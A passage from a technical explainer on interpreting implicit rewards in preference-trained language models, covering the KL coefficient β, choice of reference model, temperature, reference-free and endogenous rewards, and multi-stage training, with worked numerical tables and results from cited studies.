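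They measured quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with GPT-4's own answers. A correction removes the judge's bias towards long answers. The table shows these scores beside the share of pairs correct by reward (reward accuracy) and the share correct by policy (ranking accuracy).

| β | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral: pairs correct by reward | Mistral: pairs correct by policy | Tulu 2: AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu 2: pairs correct by reward | Tulu 2: pairs correct by policy |
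|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | 7.57 | – | 43.5% | 8.50 | – | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 9.38 | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 9.96 | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 10.46 | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 7.86 | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | 70.4% | degenerate | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The accuracy of the implicit reward hardly depends on β, while the accuracy of the policy's probabilities rises steeply as β falls. As β goes from 0.1 to 0.005, the difference between the two accuracies shrinks from 22 percentage points to 6 for the Mistral model and from 31 to 7 for Tulu 2. The margin formula predicts this pattern. The raters' preferences set the reward gaps, and a smaller β enlarges the policy's margins until they outweigh the reference's mistakes.

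Both models ranked pairs best at β = 0.005, but at that value the Mistral model's answers were worse than at 0.1 and the Tulu 2 model broke down. Liu and colleagues trace the instability to a small number of tokens whose probabilities changed enormously. To convey the scale, they cite a difference of −10 in average log-probability, which means a token became about 22,000 times less likely. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-response marker lost the most probability, and outputs grew longer as β fell. A smaller model, Qwen2 1.5B, did best at β = 0.02 and degenerated at 0.001.

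When Liu and colleagues replaced the SFT reference with a stronger model, the best KL coefficient, β, rose by a factor of 50 to 100. The Mistral model's best score with its own SFT model as the reference was 16.25, at β = 0.01. With Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, a better model from the same family, as the reference, its best score was 20.25, at β = 1.0. With Llama 3 70B Instruct as the reference for Tulu 2, the best β rose from 0.02 to 1.0 and the score from 10.46 to 11.17. The best β was also 1.0 when they trained the Mistral model again from the start with its own best DPO checkpoint as the reference.

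The margin formula suggests an explanation, since a large β keeps the policy's target margins close to those of the reference. This hurts when the reference is the model that needs improving, but helps when the reference already gives better answers. The Mistral model scored 20.25, close to its stronger reference's 20.55, which fits this explanation. However, a stronger reference was not enough by itself, since the Mistral model reached only 15.37 with Llama 3 as the reference, and Tulu 2 with the Mistral reference never matched its untrained score. Liu and colleagues think the reference has to resemble the model being trained, but they had no reliable way to measure the resemblance.

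*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) reports that a β of 0.01 worked best for a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained against a 10-billion-parameter reference. The method selects which tokens to train on, so the study doesn't repeat the earlier experiment, but it shows that a strong reference doesn't always need a large coefficient. An analyst who doesn't know β therefore can't infer it from the kind of reference, and a guess of 0.1 could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

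### When training stops short of the optimum

Under the assumption used so far, a smaller training coefficient β takes the policy further from the reference. Some recent work describes the opposite relationship. *SP^2DPO* (2026) associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller values with tighter anchoring to the reference, and Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, treats a larger β as more "alignment pressure".

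Kruzhilov explains how both descriptions can fit what developers observe. A small β puts the optimum further from the reference policy, but it also slows progress towards that optimum, because the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin contains β as a factor. With a fixed learning rate and a limited number of steps, the policy may barely move.

To model this, Kruzhilov assumes that learning on a pair effectively ends when the gradient falls below some tolerance τ. The policy's margin then exceeds the reference's by

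Δ* = (1/β)·log( β/τ − 1 ), for β greater than 2τ

When β is below 2τ, training makes no real progress. Above 2τ, the distance from the reference first rises with β and then falls. Kruzhilov tested this prediction on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with plain stochastic gradient descent. Among four coefficients from 0.0005 to 0.01, the final KL divergence was largest at β = 0.002, where it reached 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at β = 0.01. Optimisers that adapt their step size, such as AdamW, partly hide the effect, though it reappeared with them at very small β. All the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on models of up to 4 billion parameters, so the exact turning point will not carry over to other set-ups.

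These results count against Lambert's description of DPO, in which β explicitly sets the KL distance and training reaches exactly that solution. Multiplying Δ* by β gives a reward gap of log(β/τ − 1), which depends on the training coefficient and the stopping point. So if a model stopped learning in this way, the size of its implicit reward is weak evidence of how strongly the raters felt, even with the correct reference and β.

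In the same study, two runs on UltraFeedback had almost the same validation loss but produced models that behaved differently. One run used β = 0.01, and the other used β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the implicit reward gaps, so the similar losses suggest roughly similar gaps when each model's rewards are computed with its own β. Yet one model's KL divergence from the reference was about three times the other's, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

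Pollanen tested 13 coefficients between 0.0005 and 0.1 on three 7-billion-parameter models, with only 200 training steps each. On Mistral 7B, the score for logic questions was positive at only three values near 0.01 in the main run, and changing the random seed could reverse the sign. Pollanen also trained five copies at β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200, and compared them with copies trained only at 0.01 for 200 steps. The average logic score was −0.12 for the longer schedule and 0.29 for the shorter one. There were only three logic questions, and the lower score may be due to the extra 200 steps rather than the initial training at 0.02. Either way, models with the same final β had different probabilities, so their implicit rewards also differed when measured against any shared reference model.

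Sweeps in reinforcement learning do not point to a standard value for β either. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found the best results at 0.03, the middle of three settings, though the experimenters adjusted an exploration bonus along with β. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a coefficient of 0.3 had opposite effects on two tasks for Qwen2.5-0.5B. On a planning task, the penalty preserved the initial model's varied answers, and at least one of eight attempts was correct 82.5 per cent of the time. On a mathematical task, the figure was 20.7 per cent, compared with 81.6 per cent for a method that rehearses earlier correct solutions. A strong penalty keeps the policy near the initial model, so how much it helps depends on what that model can already do.

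### Runs without a single coefficient

Some training runs have no single KL coefficient. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that RLHF developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. The final value is then the natural one to use, if the policy had time to settle. *SP^2DPO* assigns a separate β to every preference pair. Computing such a model's implicit reward with one coefficient exaggerates the reward gaps for pairs with a small β, and if two pairs for the same prompt had different coefficients, there may be no single reward that fits both.

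In other runs the developer repeatedly replaces the reference with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds with the same reward and the same β have the same optimum as one round with β/k, because each round multiplies the policy by exp(r/β) and the exponents add. For example, five rounds at 0.1 are equivalent to one round at 0.02. An analyst who combines the original reference with the recorded 0.1 would make the reward five times too large. The equivalence applies to the optimum, and training results can differ. In experiments the two procedures reached similar scores from the reward model, but the repeated resets did significantly better on the true reward. Stages with different coefficients need a further calculation.

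Finally, there may be no KL penalty. *AGPO* (2026) compared β = 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 in training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with verifiable rewards. First-attempt accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 77.2, 76.8 and 76.3 per cent respectively, so it was slightly higher without the penalty. A reading coefficient of 0 makes every implicit reward zero. Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, so if the trained model still resembles the initial one, that is because training was limited. The log ratio of the trained model to the initial model still measures what training changed, but it does not correspond to any trade-off between reward and penalty that the developer set.

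### Sampling temperature

Users can also change a model's probabilities after training, by setting a sampling temperature T. A temperature below 1 makes likely outputs likelier, and one above 1 evens the probabilities out. Suppose first that the temperature acts on whole responses, so that the new policy is proportional to π(y|x)^(1/T). Every margin of the policy is then divided by T, and the implicit reward gap becomes

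β·( margin of π/T − margin of π_ref )

If the reference weights all responses equally, its margin is zero, so temperature T multiplies the reward gap by 1/T. This has the same effect as changing the reading coefficient from β to β/T. With any other reference, temperature rescales the policy's margin but not the reference's, so the order of responses can change.

The table shows the three-response example at a temperature of 0.5, with the SFT model as the reference and β = 1. Applying this temperature squares each of the final model's probabilities and divides each result by the sum of the squares.

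| | Final model | Final model at T = 0.5 | SFT model | Reward before | Reward at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct answer | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.60 | −0.18 | 0.09 |
| B, hedged answer | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| C, refusal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Order | | | | C, B, A | A, C, B |

The direct answer moves from last place to first. Up to a function of the prompt, the new reward is 1/T times the old one plus β·(1/T − 1)·log π_ref(y|x). When T is below 1, the second term favors responses that are more likely under the reference. The reference here is the SFT model, which gives the direct answer a probability of 0.6. Applying the same temperature to the reference would remove the second term and restore the original order.

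Samplers apply the temperature to each token in turn rather than to the whole response. Suppose a response begins with "Yes" with probability 0.6 or "No" with probability 0.4, and "Yes" has two equally likely continuations while "No" has only one. The three responses have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the "No" response is the most likely. Squaring the whole-response probabilities and renormalizing raises it to 0.47. Doing the same to the token probabilities raises "Yes" to 0.69, so each "Yes" response has a probability of 0.35 and the "No" response has 0.31. Token-level temperature can therefore reverse the order of two responses even when the reference weights all responses equally.

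## Reading the reward without a reference model

An analyst without a reference model can drop that term from the formula and score responses by their log-probability under the policy alone. People often call this using a uniform reference, but "uniform" can mean two things when texts vary in length, and a short and a long answer can rank in opposite orders depending on which meaning is used.

### Two uniform references

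The equal-weight reference gives every response the same weight, whatever its length. This weight cancels when two responses are compared, so the implicit reward reduces to the reference-free reward, β·log π(y|x). Each additional token lowers this reward because its probability is below 1.

The uniform-token reference draws each token at random from the vocabulary, which includes the marker that ends the response. If the vocabulary has |V| tokens, a response of |y| tokens has probability |V|^(−|y|), and the implicit reward is

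β·( log π(y|x) + |y|·log|V| )

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log|V| is 10.82, so each token adds 10.82 nats (units of natural logarithm) to the log ratio. An additional token raises the reward whenever the policy gives it a probability above 1 in 50,000, as it does for almost every token in fluent text.

Suppose a policy can answer a question in 20 tokens or in 100, and the tokens in each answer have an average log-probability of −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.6. The table gives the rewards for β = 1.

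| | 20-token answer | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −10 | −50 |
| Log-probability under the uniform-token reference | −216 | −1,082 |
| Reward, equal-weight reference | −10 | −50 |
| Reward, uniform-token reference | 206 | 1,032 |

The short answer wins by 40 under the equal-weight reference and loses by 826 under the uniform-token reference. The flip rule gives the same result because the policy's margin of 40 for the short answer lies between the equal-weight reference's margin of 0 and the uniform-token reference's margin of 866.

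Of the two references, only the uniform-token reference is a probability distribution over texts of unlimited length. It draws the end marker with probability 1 in 50,000 at each step, so its average response is 50,000 tokens long, but its probabilities still add up to 1. The equal-weight reference gives the same weight to infinitely many responses, so any weight above zero makes the sum infinite. Capping the length solves this problem, but nearly all of the probability then falls on responses of the maximum length, because each extra position multiplies the number of possible texts by about 50,000.

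One possible compromise is to weight each response by exp(−c·|y|), which makes the reward log π(y|x) + c·|y|. The two answers tie at c = 0.5, and the long one has the higher reward at any larger c. However, without a cap on length, the weights have a finite sum only if c exceeds log(|V| − 1), which is again about 10.82.

The uniform-token reward also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If two answers are equally probable under the policy but one takes 30 more tokens, perhaps because it is in a language the tokeniser handles poorly, that answer's reward is 325 higher. Using bytes instead of tokens also changes the reference. A 100-token text has a log-probability of −1,082 under uniform tokens, but if it has 400 bytes, its log-probability under uniform bytes is −2,218.

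When the reference is another language model, its tokeniser matters less, because each model adds up log-probabilities over its own tokens and the difference between the totals is still a log ratio for the whole response. Liu and colleagues point out that Tulu 2 and Llama 3 split text differently, yet Tulu 2 improved when they trained it with Llama 3 as the reference. The analyst cannot compute a log ratio for each token in such a case, because the two models' tokens do not line up.

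### Entropy bonuses and token penalties

Each uniform reference corresponds to a different training objective. For the equal-weight reference, the objective is

E[ r(x, y) ] + β·H(π)

where H(π) is again the policy's entropy. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β), and solving for the reward gives β·log π(y|x) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Liu and colleagues prove this, and they also prove a counterpart to Theorem 1, in which every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β·log π(y|x). Their proof needs the sum of exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses to be finite. For a bounded reward and unlimited length it is infinite, so the result then requires a cap on length.

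For the uniform-token reference u, the KL divergence works out as

KL( π ‖ u ) = −H(π) + log|V| · E[ |y| ]

Penalising this divergence is therefore equivalent to adding an entropy bonus and subtracting β·log|V| for every token. If all responses have the same length, the total per-token penalty is constant, so the optimum is the same as with the entropy bonus alone. Otherwise the optimum can differ, because the policy can change the total penalty by writing longer or shorter responses. Levine's assumption that all actions are equally likely doesn't affect the optimum when every episode has the same number of steps, but it can for a language model, which also chooses when to stop.

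The entropy bonus favors longer responses, and the uniform-token penalty favors shorter ones. A policy whose tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5 has an entropy of about 0.5 nats per token, so the bonus adds 0.5·β per token, while the penalty subtracts 10.32·β. If the policy is optimal, the reward must offset whichever effect applies. An analyst who assumes the bonus therefore infers a reward that falls with length, and one who assumes the penalty infers a reward that rises with length.

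### Preference training without a reference

Liu and colleagues tested the entropy-regularised version in training. They kept the DPO loss but replaced the log ratio with the log-probability, so that the loss became

−log σ( β·log π(y_w|x) − β·log π(y_l|x) )

The table compares the result with DPO for the Mistral model, each at its best β.

| | Best β | AlpacaEval 2 | Pairs correct by policy | Mean output length |
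|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205.0 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359.4 |
| Reference-free loss | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 744.5 |

The reference-free model ordered more pairs correctly than the DPO model, but its answers scored lower and were about twice as long. They were long even though the reward falls with length, because the reward formula describes a finished policy, while the entropy bonus acts during training. At β = 100, the bonus for writing additional uncertain tokens is large.

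The formula for the optimum supports this. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer to another, the optimal policy's margin is log(0.6/0.4)/100, or 0.004, so the two answers should be almost equally likely whatever their lengths. An SFT model like the policy in the length example starts with a margin of 40 in favour of the shorter answer. Training has to remove nearly all of that margin, and one way to do so is to make the model less likely to stop.

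Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their measurements of the end-of-response marker are compatible with it. The reference-free models gave the marker more extreme probabilities than the DPO models did, and distinguished less between preferred and rejected responses. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference stabilises training, and suggest the reference-free loss needs a large β because higher entropy helps prevent degenerate output. The comparison covers only the Mistral model.

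Other reference-free methods include a way to control length or keep the model stable. ORPO, which adds a term for imitating the preferred response, scored 14.7 in a setting that Liu and colleagues call comparable. SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, so its reward is (β/|y|)·log π(y|x). Under this reward, both answers in the length example score −0.5.

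We can still find a reference that makes SimPO's reward the implicit reward, by removing the effect of the reward from the policy as before. This reference is proportional to π(y|x)^(1 − 1/|y|), which is the probability of the response with one average token left out. It changes whenever the policy changes, so comparing two models by average log-probability uses a different reference for each.

Length normalisation also makes coefficients hard to compare. For a response of 100 tokens, the β of 5 in the OLMo 2 recipe is the same as β = 0.05 on the ordinary log ratio.

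### The unprompted model as the reference

A language model can also assign a probability p(y) to a response without seeing the prompt. With p(y) as the reference, the implicit reward is β·log(π(y|x)/p(y)), which measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the response. If p(y) is the average of π(y|x) over all prompts, the log ratio is the pointwise mutual information between prompt and response, a standard measure of how strongly two events are associated.

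Liu and colleagues arrive at this reference from the other side, by asking how likely the prompt is given the response. Bayes' theorem gives

log p(x|y) = log π(y|x) − log p(y) + log p(x)

and the last term is the same for every response to the prompt. Scoring a response by how well one could guess the question from it is therefore equivalent to using p(y) as the reference.

For example, a model may give a stock refusal with probability 0.3 and a particular detailed answer with probability 0.1. The reference-free reward is −1.20 for the refusal and −2.30 for the answer, so the refusal ranks first. Without the prompt, the refusal might have probability 0.05 and the answer 0.0001. Dividing by these probabilities before taking the log gives rewards of 1.79 for the refusal and 6.91 for the answer, which reverses the order.

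Much of the length penalty cancels because p(y) also falls with every token, but the result still depends on length. If the tokens in the earlier length example had an average log-probability of −2 without the prompt, each would add 1.5 to the reward on average, giving the long answer 150 and the short one 30. Tokens that the model predicts equally well without the prompt add nothing.

The reward also depends on which model supplies p(y). Suppose a developer trains a model to end every answer with the same advertisement. If p(y) comes from the trained model, the advertisement is about as likely without the prompt as with it, so it gets almost no reward even though the developer trained for it. The reward is large if p(y) comes from an earlier model that did not advertise. Liu and colleagues used the frozen SFT model, so their ratio only approximates the trained policy's own mutual information.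 Training with this reference at β = 0.01 gave a score of 13.63 and a mean length of 389.3, which was better than the reference-free loss but worse than DPO.

### A reward in the logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. An analyst can compute it from the model's outputs without preference data or a second model to serve as the reference.

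Their argument treats each token as a separate decision. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes text generation in the same way: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. Only the reward is missing, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to supply it by finding a reward for which the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so.

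Write s for the text so far, a for the next token and s′ for the text after adding a, and set β to 1. A network computes a raw score f(s, a), called a logit, for each possible token, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The logarithm of the normalising sum is

W(s) = log Σ_a f̃(s, a), with f̃(s, a) = exp( f(s, a) )

so that log π(a|s) = f(s, a) − W(s).

Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus has quantities of the same form. The soft Q-value of a token is its immediate reward plus the best total of reward and entropy that can follow it. The optimal policy's token probabilities are the exponentials of the soft Q-values divided by their sum, and the logarithm of that sum is the soft value of the state. One method of inverse reinforcement learning searches for the soft Q-values that make the demonstrated tokens most likely. Next-token training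 solves the same problem, since it searches for the logits that make the training text most likely. Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that the logits are soft Q-values.

The soft Bellman equation says that a soft Q-value equals the immediate reward plus the soft value of the next state. Turning it round, which is the job of the inverse soft Bellman operator, gives the reward for a single token:

r(s, a) = f(s, a) − W(s′) = log π(a|s) + W(s) − W(s′)

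When we add these rewards over a whole response, the intermediate W terms cancel. If the value after the last token is zero, the sum is log π(y|x) + W(x). For whole responses, the endogenous reward is therefore equivalent to the reference-free reward and has the same length penalty. Li, Xu and colleagues assume in their theory that padding brings all responses to the same length. If padding positions count as tokens, this makes the two uniform references coincide, but the length penalty remains because real tokens still lower log π(y|x) and predictable padding does not.

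The rewards for single tokens contain less information than they appear to, because they depend on offsets that next-token training does not determine. Adding the same number to every logit at one position leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it changes W at that position and moves reward between neighbouring tokens.

| | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with W = 0 at both positions | −0.69 | −1.39 | −2.08 |
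| Reward after adding 5 to all logits at the second position | −5.69 | 3.61 | −2.08 |

The token with the higher reward changes, although both networks produce the same text with the same probabilities. An analyst who can query only probabilities cannot compute these token rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) treats log π as one convenient member of a family of rewards that explain the same behaviour, and notes that choosing one requires a further convention, such as setting one action's reward to zero.

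The offsets also affect an extension that Li, Xu and colleagues propose. Some existing methods ask a model whether an answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the answer's reward. Li, Xu and colleagues present this as a special case of their method, where "Yes" is the response and the question and answer together are the prompt. But two answers then belong to different prompts, so the prompt term W(x) no longer cancels when we compare them, and dropping it needs a separate justification.

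### Tests of the endogenous reward

The equations above hold for any network, even one with random weights, because every policy is optimal for its own log-probabilities under an entropy bonus. Training matters only for the claim that the reward reflects what the writers of the training text were pursuing. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the assumption behind this claim, that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations. For a base model, the demonstrators are everyone who wrote its pretraining text. Li, Xu and colleagues themselves observe that responses common in that text get a high reward, and warn that training on the reward could amplify a model's biases.

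They also prove a bound on the error. Let ε be the largest difference between the model's and the demonstrators' log-probabilities over all tokens and contexts. For responses of H tokens and β = 1, the preference probabilities inferred from the model differ from those under the demonstrators' reward by at most H·ε/2. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With 100 tokens, this requires ε to be less than 0.02. For answers of ordinary length, the model would therefore have to match the demonstrators almost exactly on every token in every context.

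The evidence that the reward is useful comes mainly from experiments, which Li, Xu and colleagues describe as initial. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the endogenous reward chose the better response 70.2 per cent of the time. The best method that prompted the same model for a judgement reached 64.6 per cent, and the best of four purpose-trained reward models reached 70.1. The 0.1-point lead over the trained model is too small to support the claim that the endogenous reward is better. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the endogenous reward's average over the four subject areas is 71.5, not 70.2. The endogenous reward did best on chat, with 84.7 per cent, but at least one trained model beat it on each of mathematics, code and safety.

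In another test, Li, Xu and colleagues added a description of one of four fields, such as academic writing or entertainment, to the prompt. Each prompt worked best on pairs from its own field. On academic pairs, the academic prompt scored 76.9 per cent and the entertainment prompt 30.4 per cent, well below chance. The prompt can thus change the ranking substantially, as one would expect of a score built from π(y|x).

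In these tests, Li, Xu and colleagues scored each response with a discounted sum of token rewards, multiplying the weight by 0.93 or 0.95 at each step, on the grounds that early tokens influence later ones. This softens the length penalty. If we ignore the W terms, a discount of 0.95 shrinks the short answer's lead in the length example from 40 to 3.5. Discounting also stops the W terms from cancelling. In the two-token example, the discounted score is −2.01 before the shift in logits and −2.26 after it, so the ranking of whole responses can depend on numbers that the model's probabilities do not determine.

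Li, Xu and colleagues then used the frozen reward from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to train the same model on mathematics. Its average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent. They compared it only with the untrained model, so the gain may have little to do with a discovered objective. Training on log π with an entropy bonus of the original weight would return π. With their KL coefficient of 0.01, no discount and the initial model as the reference, the optimum is proportional to π^101, which puts almost all its probability on the most likely responses. The improvement may therefore come from concentrating probability on those responses, much as a low sampling temperature does. The length penalty may also have helped. In their sample problem, the untrained model kept running code until it reached a limit, while the trained model gave a short solution.

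In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that the endogenous reward measures how likely a step is, not whether it is logically sound. They give each token an extra reward term based on the model's divergence from a consensus of sampled solutions that pass a final check, and report reasoning accuracy 8.5 to 14.2 per cent above standard endogenous rewards. However, the extra terms are differences between successive states, so without discounting they also telescope, and the ranking of complete responses by log-probability stays the same. Any improvement must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as the check on solutions or the way it distributes credit among steps.

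Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, derive much the same reward from SFT models but modify it. They drop the W terms, which they consider noisy. Because the raw log-probability favours short answers, they also subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through supervised fine-tuning, which puts a reference model back into the formula. They found that discount factors between 0.93 and 0.99 performed worse than no discounting, possibly because the log ratio already reduces the length penalty that discounting would correct.

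They trained four models with and without the halfway checkpoint, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of the original SFT models on AlpacaEval. With the checkpoint, the trained models won between 57.3 and 66.7 per cent of comparisons. With the log-probability alone, they won between 44.5 and 50.6 per cent, so they were roughly level with the SFT models or worse.

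## Models trained in several stages: base model, SFT model or earlier checkpoint

The halfway checkpoint in *Beyond Imitation* is one of many earlier versions of a model that could serve as its reference. If a model went through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, the obvious candidates are the base model and the SFT model. A simple identity links their log ratios, where each name stands for the probability which that model gives to a response:

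log( final/base ) = log( final/SFT ) + log( SFT/base )

The log ratio measures only the change from the last stage of training when the reference is the SFT model, and the sum of all changes since pretraining when it is the base model. The table shows this split for the three-response example.

| | SFT/base | Final/SFT | Final/base |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct answer | 0.41 | −0.18 | 0.22 |
| B, hedged answer | 1.10 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
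| C, refusal | −1.61 | 0.69 | −0.92 |

Preference training made refusals more likely, but supervised fine-tuning had already made them much rarer, and the total over both stages is negative.

The identity extends to any number of checkpoints. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1. Supervised fine-tuning on a small set of example conversations produced a checkpoint called Dev1, and reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning then produced Dev2. More supervised fine-tuning, on reasoning and other text, produced Dev3, and reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks produced R1. The table gives their scores on a mathematics competition and on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

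| | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general instructions) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Benchmark scores indicate what each stage changed, although they are not log ratios. With Dev3 as the reference, R1's implicit reward should mainly favour answers that a judge of general instruction-following rates highly. It should favour correct mathematics much more strongly if the reference is Dev1, because most of the gain in mathematics came between Dev1 and Dev3.

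### Stages with different coefficients

Suppose that a developer trains a base model on a reward r₁ with coefficient β₁, and then trains the result on a reward r₂ with coefficient β₂, using the intermediate model as the second reference. If both stages reach their optimum, each stage's log ratio is its reward divided by its coefficient, up to a function of the prompt. The two rewards therefore add up to

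β₁·log( intermediate/base ) + β₂·log( final/intermediate )

An analyst who instead uses the base model as the reference with a single coefficient β gets β·(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂), which gives more weight to the reward from whichever stage had the smaller coefficient. The ratio of β₁ to β₂ can therefore affect how responses are ranked, while β still only rescales the result.

In the three-response example, the SFT model is the intermediate model. The table keeps β₂ at 1 and varies β₁.

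| β₁ | A, direct answer | B, hedged answer | C, refusal | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.18 | 0.00 | 0.69 | C, B, A |
| 0.1 | −0.14 | 0.11 | 0.53 | C, B, A |
| 0.3 | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.21 | B, C, A |
| 1 | 0.22 | 1.10 | −0.92 | B, A, C |

The hedged answer and the refusal swap ranks at β₁ = log 2/log 15, or about 0.256, and the direct answer overtakes the refusal at 0.43. Between these values, the hedged answer ranks first, the refusal second and the direct answer third. Neither the SFT model nor the base model gives this order when it is the only reference.

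The weighted sum is itself an implicit reward against a different reference. Up to a function of the prompt, it equals β₂·log(final/ρ), where

ρ is proportional to SFT^(1 − β₁/β₂) · base^(β₁/β₂)

This reference is the SFT model when β₁ is zero and the base model when the coefficients are equal. At β₁ = 0.3 it gives the three responses probabilities of 0.58, 0.24 and 0.18. The ratio of the coefficients therefore determines the reference. Although nobody trained this reference distribution, the final model is optimal for r₁ + r₂ under a penalty towards it.

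The OLMo 2 recipe described earlier shows how unequal the weights can be. For a response of 100 tokens, its coefficients are effectively 0.05 in DPO and 0.01 in reinforcement learning. At the optimum, a reward gap of 1 would therefore shift the margin by 20 in DPO and by 100 in reinforcement learning. Multiplying each stage's margin by its coefficient would remove this imbalance, but the DPO reward would still be in units of the raters' noise and the reinforcement learning reward in the automatic checker's points.

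### The missing coefficient of supervised fine-tuning

In the usual pipeline, the stage after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of example responses, or demonstrations. Its objective contains no reward, reference policy or KL coefficient, so there is no coefficient to restore. With enough data and training, the SFT model would reproduce the distribution of the demonstrations, whichever base model it started from.

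The log ratio of the SFT model to the base model measures how the demonstrations differ from what the base model would have written. Suppose 10 per cent of the demonstrations for some prompt are refusals, and the SFT model learns to refuse at that rate. If the base model refused 50 per cent of the time, the log ratio for refusals is −1.61. If it refused 5 per cent of the time, the log ratio is 0.69. The sign differs even though the people who wrote the demonstrations may have had the same views about refusing in both cases.

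An analyst can still multiply this log ratio by some β₁ and call the result a reward, but the training records contain no value for β₁. In the three-response example, the relative ranking of hedging and refusing depends on whether the analyst chooses a β₁ above 0.256.

### References that move during training

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, distinguishes the reference policy, which is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, from the "old" policy, which the trainer refreshes during training. The old policy generates the responses for the next update, and the training algorithm limits how far that update can move from it. The KL penalty does not include the old policy, so the log ratio between the current and old policies is not an implicit reward.

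Some developers refresh the reference policy as well. For R1-Zero, a sister model of R1 that had no supervised fine-tuning, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier report on the same models, gives a KL coefficient of 0.001 and 10,400 training steps, with the latest policy replacing the reference every 400 steps. That makes 26 rounds. By the rule given earlier, K rounds on the same reward have the same optimum as one round at β/K, which here is about 0.000038. The optimum would also be the same after 13 rounds at 0.0005, so the endpoint does not reveal the coefficient. More generally, rounds with different coefficients are equivalent to one round whose coefficient satisfies

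1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂ + … + 1/β_K

For R1-Zero, "the reference used in training" could mean any of 26 models. The last is the checkpoint from step 10,000, and the log ratio of R1-Zero to that checkpoint reflects only changes from the final 400 steps of training.

The rule requires the same reward in every round, but the reward often changes during long runs. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in a series of runs with β = 0.0001. As the policy moved away from the reference, the KL term could dominate the loss and shrink the updates. NVIDIA therefore replaced the reference with a recent checkpoint and restarted the optimiser when validation scores fell or stopped improving. It also added instruction-following tasks in the third run, and a penalty for responses that failed to end properly in the fourth and fifth. If every round had reached its optimum,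 the log ratio of the final model to the initial one would be the sum of the round rewards, each divided by its coefficient. A reward would therefore count once for each round in which it applied.

Developers also update the reference during training to limit sudden changes in the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward that favours short reasoning, which can cause a model to collapse into stopping early and forget how to reason. Regularly updating the reference discourages large sudden changes but allows the model to move far from its starting point over the whole run.

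The training path affects the result even when the optimum is the same. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared resetting the reference with keeping it fixed, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarised forum posts. The model's summaries beat human-written ones 78.1 per cent of the time with resets and 62.2 per cent with a fixed reference and a tuned β, as scored by a separate reward model treated as the true judge. The paper also tested keeping the initial reference and lowering β in step with the resets, which gives the same optimum as resetting in every round. This did better than a constant β but worse than resetting. Because resetting the reference and lowering β produced models that behave differently, the models' implicit rewards against the initial model also differ, although the formula predicts the same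 reward for both.

### Moving references in preference training

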